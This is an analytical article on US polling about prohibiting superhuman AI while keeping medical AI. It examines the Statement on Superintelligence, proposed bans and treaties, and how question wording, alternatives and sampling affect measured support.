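# Public opinion on banning superhuman AI and supporting medical AI

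## What a ban with medical exemptions assumes about voters

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, means AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to halt or forbid that work. Many of them also want to keep medical AI, meaning systems that search for drugs, read scans, help doctors choose a treatment or answer patients' questions. Such a law would ban superhuman AI but exempt medical or scientific AI.

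Polls seem to show support both for restricting superhuman AI and for developing advanced AI for medicine. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reports a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. In it, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The pollster's own report on the same survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level AI", the survey's term for autonomous AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Concluding from these two figures that voters already want a ban with a medical exemption requires several more assumptions.

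### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported more than a thousand signatories at the launch, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) puts the number who signed in late 2025 at about 68,000.

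In March 2023 the Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without proposing a policy. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 text between these two earlier appeals because it proposes a policy, but only for superintelligence. The proposed ban has no end date and would last until a stated test is met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the text, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

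Medicine comes up in the context paragraph, not in the operative sentence below it. That paragraph describes AI tools as having the potential for "unprecedented health and prosperity" and superintelligence as a separate thing that companies are building alongside them. Some signatories were more explicit. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Institute's account of the launch, quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore asking for rapid development of AI that helps cure diseases, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asking for much the same. On this view, the ban hardly needs a medical exemption, because every medical system worth having falls outside the definition of superintelligence.

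Because the proposal demands public buy-in, public opinion would decide how long the ban lasts, as well as affecting whether it passes. If scientists agreed tomorrow that they could build superintelligence safely, the ban would still stand until the public supported building it. The Institute applied this condition on launch day, when it released its poll with the Statement and cited the poll as proof that buy-in was missing.

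But the signatories did not say how to measure buy-in. A poll, a referendum and a vote in a legislature could each give a different answer, and people's opinions could change once they learned about the subject. *Deliberative Polling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the public as quite uninformed about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of task), probably because nobody has time to study every remote danger. It proposes briefing a sample of citizens and letting them discuss the subject before asking their opinion. If the essay is right, an ordinary poll is a poor way to decide when to lift a ban, and perhaps whether to impose one.

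Other documents have nevertheless repeated the two conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill to stop the construction of new AI data centers, quotes them among the bill's justifications. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 includes both nearly word for word, in the text published on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*. The declaration's backers range from trade unions to conservative broadcasters, and they too launched it with a poll of its principles, as Hardin (2026) reported in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Some sponsors, however, want a ban that public opinion could not lift. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

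### Why it matters whether voters already agree

Some months before the Statement, Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, made the case about voters in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. Developers can build very capable "Tool AI" without that combination, he writes, and such tools could transform medicine. In his view, the public wants these tools but not smarter-than-human AI, and he concludes that "we can have one without the other."

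A voter holds the split view if they support both prohibiting superhuman AI and continuing medical AI. If most voters already hold it, campaigners can skip persuasion and show politicians that a majority exists. If not, somebody has to persuade voters first, and the campaigners believe there is little time.

Aguirre writes in the essay that overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful AI development, but also that political and social will is the key missing ingredient. These claims are in some tension. Both can be true only if majority support in a poll is not yet political will. People can agree with a proposal when a pollster reads it out and never think of it when they vote.

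A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, gives an idea of what voters would be agreeing to. Under the text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose, states would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers had spent on models near the state of the art in August 2025. Two provisions protect medicine:

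- A technical body could authorise carve-outs for medical technology, in some cases above the limit. The United States and China would each hold a veto.
- Research on diagnosis or drug discovery would remain free, provided it did not advance general cognitive capabilities.

Whether a medical AI system would be allowed depends mostly on how general it is and how much computation went into it. A tool built for one medical job, such as reading scans, should pass easily. People could go on using existing general-purpose models, such as large language models that answer health questions among thousands of others, but a company could not train a much larger successor without special permission, however many patients it might help. The drafters accept that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and some of those would presumably be medical.

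### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument from the polls to the split view looks like this:

1. Most voters favour prohibiting superhuman AI.
2. Most voters favour medical AI.
3. The same people hold both views.
4. They draw the line between permitted and banned systems roughly where a law would.
5. Their views survive alternatives, costs and counterarguments.

Therefore voters already hold the split view, in a form that a ban with medical exemptions could rely on.

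If premise 1 is false, campaigners have no public mandate to cite. A majority that wanted superhuman AI built would come close to the buy-in that would lift the ban. A public with no settled opinion would not have consented to building it either.

If most voters disliked medical AI, lawmakers would lose votes by exempting it, though they might still do so because the drugs and diagnoses are worth having. "Medical AI" also covers very different things, and majority support for AI in drug research does not imply majority support for a chatbot that gives health advice. Even the 83% figure is weaker support than it seems, because someone can think that curing diseases is a good reason to build a system and still think that the reasons against building it are better.

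Two large majorities in the same survey do not guarantee premise 3, that more than half of voters hold both views. If p percent of a sample give one answer and q percent give another, the share who give both is at least p + q − 100 and at most the smaller of p and q. With 64% and 83%, the overlap is between 47% and 64%. Premise 3 implies premises 1 and 2, but they are listed separately because a pollster can test each with one question. If the overlap were small, a ban with exemptions would depend on a coalition of people who each wanted only half of it. Such coalitions do pass laws, but they also break up when one half is up for negotiation.

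A large overlap between support for a ban and support for medical AI could still mislead, because people who support both may not have a view about what a law should permit. Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center describes a "dual sentiment" in the American public: people are willing to use AI for daily chores but have persistent worries about what it will do to society. Someone with both attitudes may answer one question as a patient and the next as a citizen, without ever having considered the two answers together.

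Where voters draw the line matters because they could approve of a ban whose terms they misunderstand. The survey described expert-level AI as able to diagnose and treat patients as well as specialist doctors do, and also to run companies, write critical software and learn entirely new skills without help. So the 83% were responding to a cure for disease that would come from an autonomous, general, expert-level system, which is very close to what Aguirre wants to prevent. The figure is therefore at least as much evidence against the split view as for it. A legislature that misjudged where voters draw the line would take away systems they had expected to keep and permit others they thought it had banned.

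Support for a ban may also depend on whether people have considered its drawbacks. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the Statement that any operational version of it "would not feel nice to sign", as thezvi recounts, and that research could hardly proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That seems a fair defence of a petition, but it is less useful for judging what voters would accept in a bill, because survey respondents, like signatories, approve an aim without having to weigh its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list some drawbacks of their own plan, including the loss of the US lead in AI and damage to industry and financial markets. If support for a ban fell away once people heard about these, or once a pollster offered strict regulation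 instead, the polls would have recorded only a first reaction. Campaigners would still need to persuade voters, though they might succeed.

### Reading the polls

Most poll numbers in the news are toplines, the results for a whole sample. A crosstab breaks a topline down by group, such as age or party, or by people's answers to another question. Checking premise 3 requires a crosstab of answers on the ban by answers on medical AI. Without one, the arithmetic above gives only a range.

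The margin of error measures how far a result might differ from the true figure by chance. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is one half. For 2,000 people, that maximum is 2.2 percentage points, the figure Bryson Gillette reports. The margin is larger for subgroups. The 15% of that sample who scored lowest on knowledge of AI number about 300, which gives a margin of nearly 6 points. The formula doesn't account for loaded wording, people who decline to answer, or differences between voters and the adults the survey sampled.

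It also assumes random selection. Probability panels come close by recruiting members at random, often from lists of home addresses. Opt-in panels use people who signed up to answer surveys, commonly for a small reward. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the census on traits such as age and income. *My hobby*, by nablatheta, describes this procedure from a customer's side. Weighting cannot correct for a trait nobody measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than other people, which could skew polls about AI.

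Measured support also depends on the form of the question. A pollster can ask whether people support a single proposal, or can set a forced choice between options such as a ban, strict rules and leaving companies alone. A single proposal tends to get more support, partly because nothing competes with it and partly because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Acquiescence is a particular problem for measuring the split view. A respondent who says yes to everything will say yes to both prohibiting superhuman AI and using AI in medicine, and the crosstab will count them as holding both views.

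## What polls find on prohibiting or pausing superhuman AI

Six US surveys since 2023 come close to testing premise 1, that most voters favour prohibiting superhuman AI. All six found a majority for holding the technology back in some way, with main results from 58% to 68%. Some pollsters asked about a ban, some about a pause, and one only about whether people opposed what the companies are doing.

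Several of the polls' sponsors have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public wants AI regulated in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, its press release on a September 2023 YouGov poll. PC Gamer reported that poll's figures on superintelligence in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* draws on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which the institute runs mainly to study attitudes to AI systems that might have feelings. The Future of Life Institute has the clearest interest because it campaigns for a ban.

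In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, tested the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, and the progressive news site Common Dreams published the result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a second survey by Bryson Gillette, taken a year after its work for the Future of Life Institute. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported a survey that the polling company sponsored itself. Verasight has no obvious interest in the outcome, and the majority it found is among the largest, so sponsorship alone probably does not explain the results.

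| Fieldwork | Survey | Sample | What respondents answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIMS, Sentience Institute | US adults; 3,500 people over three waves, two of them in 2023 | Support for banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% support |
| 2023 | AIMS, Sentience Institute | As above | Support for a global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI | 64% support |
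| 2–6 Sept 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 1,118 voters, ±3.2 points | Whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know |
| 30 July–4 Aug 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults, ±3.1 points | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 36% strongly favour, 31% somewhat favour, 17% not sure, 11% somewhat oppose, 5% strongly oppose |
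| 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, ±2.2 points | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never, 34% only once shown to be safe, 16% ambiguous, 16% as normal business or faster, 4% remainder |
| 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | As above | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
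| Sept 2026 | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose, 7% remainder |
| Late Sept 2026 | Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Sampling error cannot account for any of these majorities, since even the 58% has a margin of only about 3 points by the formula given earlier. The stated margins are not quite comparable. Verasight's 3.1 points is more than the 2.5 that the formula gives for 1,509 people, presumably because the company allows for the extra uncertainty from weighting. Bryson Gillette's 2.2 includes no such allowance, and a similar one would raise it to about 2.7.

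Recruitment is a bigger worry. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. In 2025, Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel. It describes them all as randomly selected, but people drawn at random from a volunteer panel are still volunteers. Verasight combines random recruitment, by postal address and text message, with online targeting. If volunteers use AI more than other people do, these polls probably understate support for restrictions. In the 2025 survey, 42% of people who wanted development of superhuman AI to go ahead used AI tools daily, while 27% of those who wanted it held back had never used one.

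The table can't establish a trend. Bryson Gillette's 64% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 aren't comparable, because the first adds up two answers that adults could choose from a list, and the second is the share of registered voters who oppose companies building the technology.

### Four positions

The questions cover four positions that would lead to different laws, or to no law at all:

- Never build it. The ban stays in force whatever scientists later learn about safety. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this position on superintelligence.
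- Do not build it until someone proves it safe. This is a conditional ban, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, and it could last two years or for ever, depending on whether anybody can supply the proof.
- Pause until there are rules. The pause ends when a legislature or regulator acts, even if the rules are weak and nobody has proved anything.
- Oppose companies building it. This is a view about what companies ought to do. Someone can hold it and still reject a ban, perhaps because they trust the government even less, or because they would like a public laboratory to do the work.

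The polls show the clearest support for a conditional ban, if people who answer "never" are counted as supporting it. Majorities also favour a pause until there are rules and oppose companies building superhuman AI. The polls do not show a majority for "never", which 30% chose in the one survey that offered it alongside milder options.

When pollsters asked about one proposal at a time, support grew surprisingly little as the proposal got milder. Milder proposals ought to also draw support from people who want stricter ones. Someone who wants no superhuman AI at all would presumably prefer a conditional ban to none, so it seems fair to count the "never" group towards a conditional ban. By the same reasoning, most people who want proof of safety would prefer a pause to nothing.

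### "Never" and "not until it is proven safe"

The Future of Life Institute survey is the best evidence on premise 1, because respondents could choose between a permanent ban, a conditional ban and continued development. In that survey, 30% chose "never", and 34% would allow superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. Bryson Gillette calls these two groups, 64% in total, "not bought in". The 16% it calls "bought in" would let companies proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only about 5% of all respondents chose the latter.

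The Future of Life Institute's summary is easy to misread. It gives 64% for waiting until there is scientific agreement on safety, then adds the people who would never build superhuman AI, though the 64% already includes them. "Scientific agreement" is also slightly stronger than the pollster Bryson Gillette's description of the answer, which requires confirmation of safety but doesn't specify who would confirm it. The Statement's test is stricter than what these respondents endorsed.

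A campaign's support among the 64% would depend on the law it proposed. Nearly all of them might support a conditional ban. A campaign for a permanent ban could count on only the 30% who chose "never", since the other 34% could have chosen that option and did not. Some of the 34% might still vote for a permanent ban if the alternative were no restriction, but the survey did not include that choice.

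People who chose to wait for proof may also have had very different waits in mind. One might expect a company to demonstrate safety within a year, while another might think that nobody ever could, which is in practice close to answering "never". They may also disagree about who should judge the proof. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the leading answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies themselves fourth. This suggests that most people would not let a developer certify its own system, but it does not show how much evidence they would require.

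Respondents answered the same question about expert-level AI, and 17% said never, while 40% said that developers should halt until it was proven controllable and safe. Together that is 57%, only 7 points below the total for superhuman AI. The bigger change is in the mix:

| | Never | Not until proven safe | Total held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | 17% | 40% | 57% |
| Superhuman AI | 30% | 34% | 64% |

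Asking about superhuman rather than expert-level AI, then, mostly leads people who already want restrictions to want stricter ones, and adds fairly few new supporters. Bryson Gillette's profile of the 64% supports this. Only 18% of that group, or about 12% of all adults, had ambiguous views on expert-level AI or supported it. Most of the others, roughly half of all adults, would restrict both kinds. A law that stopped only superhuman AI would match the stated preferences of the 12% but fall short of what the rest of the 64% asked for.

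The executive summary of the pollster's report appears to contain a small error. It puts support for expert-level AI at just under 10%, while the detailed results put it at 17%. The subgroup figures average 17%, so that is almost certainly the correct number.

The 64% who make up the majority are older and more often female than the population, with 45% aged 55 or over and 55% women. Ideologically, they resemble adults overall. Of the 16% who want development to go ahead, two-thirds are men and 47% are Republicans. Because older Americans vote at higher rates, the majority may be slightly larger among actual voters than among all adults.

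Two features of the questionnaire could have pushed the total up or down. First, respondents read that critics warn of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI and that supporters promise enormous benefits, and they rated lists of reasons on both sides. If they did so before stating an overall position, as the order of the pollster's report suggests, they had just considered both human extinction and the end of scarcity. That preparation was fairly balanced, but most voters would have thought about the subject less. Second, the sponsor chose the answer options, and "never" and "only once it is safe" sound more responsible than "as quickly as possible", which few people will readily pick.

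The form of the question also matters a good deal. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with a similar condition, that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they have shown that they can control it. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% agreed. That is 18 points above the Future of Life Institute's 64%, which came from a question that offered other options. The samples and dates differ, and opinion may have hardened between the polls, but people's tendency to agree with statements put to them probably explains part of the gap. The 64% therefore seems safer to rely on.

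### Pausing until something happens

In a separate question, respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey rated several approaches to advanced AI one by one, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. This pause covered advanced AI in general, while the survey's other 64% figure concerned superhuman AI. The figures match by coincidence, and nothing shows that the same people make up both groups.

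Respondents could also support conflicting approaches. In the same list, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both, although development cannot be slow and paused at the same time. Some of those respondents may have meant a pause now and strict rules later, while others probably just favoured caution. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% of them also supported unrestricted development. The 64% is therefore better read as the share who find a pause acceptable than as the share who would choose it.

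Verasight's question had an easier condition for ending the pause, which would last only until stronger regulations were in place. Congress could pass those in a single session. The question also covered AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", a lower bar than superhuman AI. Someone who approves of superhuman AI but wants stronger regulations first could support this pause, so the 67% is not strong evidence of support for prohibition.

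The wording also began by attributing the proposal to "some experts", which lends it authority, without mentioning that other experts disagree. But Verasight did let people with no opinion answer "not sure", and 17% did. Far more people strongly favoured the pause (36%) than strongly opposed it (5%). Politicians often care more about how strongly people feel than about total support, because people with strong views are more likely to act on them.

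The Data for Progress question combined a pause with a permanent ban because the bill does. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 that the pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence elsewhere. Overall, 68% of respondents supported the pause and ban together, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans. The 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is small for a bill with two left-wing sponsors.

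But the answers do not show which part people liked. Voters who wanted a pause but had doubts about a permanent ban, or the reverse, had to accept or reject both. Only 30% chose "never" a year earlier, when they could choose "not until it is safe", so many of the 68% were probably backing the pause or would have accepted a ban that could be lifted. Support for "never" may have grown during the eventful year between the surveys, but a single combined question cannot show that. As a package, the bill starts with a lead of 43 points.

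### Bans with nothing to compare them to

In 2023 the Sentience Institute found 63% support for banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. The question included no condition or end date, so respondents couldn't say whether they would ever lift the ban. The 63% is about twice the share who chose "never" in 2025, and the simplest explanation is that many people who support a ban would lift it if the technology proved safe.

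The same survey found 64% support for one means of enforcement, a global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI. This is weak evidence that support for a ban holds up when people are asked about a concrete measure, because few respondents can have known which data centers are that large or what else they are used for.

Support also varied little with the severity of the measure. The Sentience Institute found 69% support for a six-month pause on AI development, 6 points more than for the ban, which had no stated end. In the YouGov poll, respondents backed regulation to prevent superintelligence by 63% to 16%, and a much milder step, a government body to audit AI, by 64% to 14%. Voters did distinguish between some proposals, with 77% wanting political advertisements to disclose their use of AI and 73% wanting companies held liable for harm. Still, the similar splits suggest that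 many respondents wanted control over AI in general and paid less attention to how much control each proposal would bring.

Two AIMS results give a rough estimate of how much the direction of a question matters. The Sentience Institute found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about supporting it, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposing it. These add up to 108%, so they cannot both describe the public. If 37% are opposed, support is at most 63%, which is 8 points lower than the favourable wording gave. Taking the same 8 points off the 63% support for a ban would leave 55%. The effect could easily differ from one question to another, but it would have to reach 13 points to remove the majority for a ban.

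In the AIMS results, majorities also supported global bans on developing sentience in AI (70%), AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%). Support for banning smarter-than-human AI was lower than for any of these. The Sentience Institute did not define its terms for respondents and warns that these answers may reflect a general sense of danger about all advanced AI. "AI-enhanced humans" could include people with AI-powered hearing aids, for example, and very few respondents can have wanted to ban those. The institute presumes that respondents were imagining something more futuristic, which is probably right, but the ambiguity means that support for a ban is weak evidence of what people would want it to cover.

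The wording of the YouGov question is less certain than that of the others. PC Gamer says in one place that it asked whether regulation should aim to delay superintelligence, and in another that it asked whether regulation should actively prevent it. Someone could easily support a delay but not prevention. If the question was about delay, it belongs with the questions about pauses. It also had the highest share of "don't know" answers in the table, at 21%, which is not surprising for September 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for less than a year.

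*US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, a review of about 28 surveys from that year by the research group AI Impacts (2023), concluded that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. A majority could still support banning superhuman AI if people see it as separate from AI in general.

### Opposing the companies

In Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey, 58% of voters opposed building superintelligent AI. This is the lowest of the main results, even though opposing a technology is a weaker position than wanting it outlawed. The definition may have affected the result. Mousicos reports that voters heard superintelligent AI described as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The question included no condition about safety, so people who would accept the technology once it was safe had no answer that clearly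 fit their view. Some probably said they opposed it, and others that they did not. The survey also found that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over such a system, slightly more than the share who opposed building it.

Because the question was about companies, it may have measured distrust of those companies as much as fear of the technology. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. People in the larger group might want to control who builds and uses powerful AI, and banning it for everyone would be only one way to do that.

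### Slowing AI down in general

The large media and university polls of autumn 2026 bear on premise 1 only indirectly, because they asked about the pace of AI development and not about superhuman AI. One advantage is that their sponsors are not campaigning for a ban. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented the latest of these polls, from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, on 8 October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said this about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

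In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said that AI was developing too fast, 15 points lower than in the AP-NORC poll three years later. Much of this apparent rise may come from how the two surveys handled uncertainty. In the AIMS survey, 19% of respondents were uncertain, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for almost everyone. Among AIMS respondents who gave an opinion, about 60% said too fast.

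By September 2026, calls to slow AI development were no longer fringe, and respondents who wanted slower development agreed with much of the industry. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump was resisting one, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

More Americans support slowing AI development than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that its poll found Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do: 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. This 30% is not directly comparable with the 64% in the Future of Life Institute survey, because "powerful AI systems" covers products that people already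 use. Halting those is a much bigger step than forbidding a technology that most people think does not yet exist. A voter could consistently choose "slow down" for AI in general and "never" for superhuman AI.

The Quinnipiac result is stronger evidence of how people respond when a milder option is available. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. No question about a ban or a pause in the table has a margin close to that. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in June 2026 to choose between safety standards and a temporary ban, 66% chose safety standards and 21% chose the ban.

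## How support for a ban changes when strict rules are an option

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about nearly the same ban twice, each time with a different alternative. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for a ban therefore depends heavily on the alternative, and most of the polls that found majorities for one did not offer strict rules as an option.

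The institute recruited respondents from opt-in web panels, weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, a tenth of the 42-point drop. Opt-in recruitment could bias the level of support measured by either question, but it is much less likely to explain the drop, because the same people answered both.

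### The three pairings

The survey contained three approaches to regulation, which voters compared two at a time. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording:

- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no requirements, and responsibility for illegal activity would fall entirely on users.
- **Mandatory standards.** Developers would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models. These would include guardrails to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from "evading human control".
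- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved that they would be safe.

In the remaining pairing, respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Standards therefore won both of their pairings, and the ban won only against no regulation.

The institute also published results by group, in the crosstabs of AI Policy Institute (2026):

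| Group | Chose the ban over no regulation | Chose the ban over standards | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 21% | 42 |
| Democrats | 73% | 26% | 47 |
| Independents | 60% | 19% | 41 |
| Republicans | 56% | 18% | 38 |
| Women | 68% | 21% | 47 |
| Men | 58% | 21% | 37 |
| Aged 65 and over | 74% | 21% | 53 |
| Aged 35–49 | 53% | 20% | 33 |
| College graduates | 63% | 13% | 50 |
| Non-graduates | 63% | 25% | 38 |

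When the alternative to a ban was no regulation, women were 10 points more likely than men to choose the ban, and the oldest voters were 21 points more likely than those aged 35 to 49. Both gaps nearly disappeared when standards were an option. These groups seem to differ mainly in how much they dislike unregulated AI, and hardly at all in how much they want a ban. For example, only 10% of women chose no regulation over the ban, compared with 26% of men.

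Education had the opposite pattern. Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation, but graduates were about half as likely as non-graduates to choose it over standards. Perhaps graduates trust regulators more. Margins of error for subgroups are wide, so small differences in the table mean little, but a 12-point gap between groups of 320 and 687 people is probably real.

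### How the same voters could give all three answers

In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Only 21% then chose a ban over standards, so at least 61% agreed with that condition but did not choose a ban.

These answers need not conflict. Someone might think that companies should have to keep AI under control, and that a law requiring this would be the best way to do it. That person would agree with the 82% and prefer standards to a ban, but may well choose a ban over no law if standards were unavailable. Each pairing shows only which of two options a voter prefers, so voters may not strongly support the option they chose.

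The earlier arithmetic for overlapping groups also applies here. At least 29% of the sample (63 + 66 − 100) chose the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban, so they ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. At least 44% chose standards in both of the pairings that included them. At most 21% could have ranked the ban first, and at most 8% could have ranked no regulation first. At least 11% gave all three majority answers, including agreement with the condition on smarter-than-human AI. The true share is probably far higher, since 11% assumes the least possible overlap.

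Some voters also prefer no rules to a ban. The share choosing no regulation rose from 8% to 17% when the alternative changed from standards to a ban. About a fifth were unsure when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, more than for either of the other pairs, perhaps because many of them wanted something in between.

Mandatory standards were the Condorcet winner among these three options, meaning they beat each of the others one to one. In this electorate, a politician who proposed a ban would hold the less popular position against an opponent who proposed standards, but the more popular one against an opponent who proposed nothing.

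### Differences between the options besides strictness

The ban in this survey is much broader than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. It covers every system more powerful than existing ones, even those far below superhuman. Read literally, it would outlaw the next version of an ordinary chatbot or a better model for drug research. A voter could reject this ban and still want to prohibit superhuman AI, so the 21% probably understates how many people would choose a narrower ban over standards, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

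The standards option also named the dangers it would prevent, bioweapons and loss of human control, while the ban option named none. Voters may have seen standards as the policy that dealt with those dangers, though a ban on more powerful systems would presumably deal with some of them too. The three pairings also mention no drawbacks of either standards or the ban. Several other questions in the survey do mention drawbacks, such as red tape and slower innovation, which fits the AI Policy Institute's description of its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached".

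The published questionnaire lists the winning option second in all three pairings. The ban came second when it won and first when it lost, so its position could have affected its support if the institute did not rotate the order. However, people who read questions on a screen more often favour the first option, and order rarely changes results by more than a few percentage points.

None of this comes close to explaining a 42-point difference. Support for federal oversight was also steadier than support for the ban, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded survey questions, some of which included arguments for and against. But respondents were offered a popular alternative only to the ban. Nearly all the oversight questions offered a laxer alternative or none, which partly explains why support for oversight was steadier.

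### The same test on data centers

The institute repeated the exercise with local data centers, this time keeping the wording of the ban the same. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to keep new ones out of their community and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them. The guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers who lose their jobs.

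The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, states that data centers win majority support once they come with guardrails, but they won a plurality of 47% when voters could choose a ban instead. Guardrails got 73% only against unregulated data centers, in a question that did not let voters keep data centers out. The majorities of both parties that the release describes as accepting a regulated data center also come from that question. When a ban was available, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and Republicans preferred the regulated data center by 54% to 29%.

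The data-center ban kept two-thirds of its support when guardrails were also an option, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. One likely reason is that some voters objected to having a data center nearby because of problems that AI safety rules don't address, such as noise and electricity demand, so they had no reason to switch. If so, most people who chose the AI ban over no regulation had worries that they thought safety standards could address.

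### "Slow down" as an alternative to "stop"

Polls by news organisations and universities found a similar pattern in autumn 2026, although they asked about AI in general. A CBS News poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though they were more hopeful about scientific advances. So even people who fear that AI will escape control may prefer slowing its development to stopping it.

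A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems. At least 43% were therefore concerned but did not choose that option. Many of them must have been among the 47% who wanted companies to slow down.

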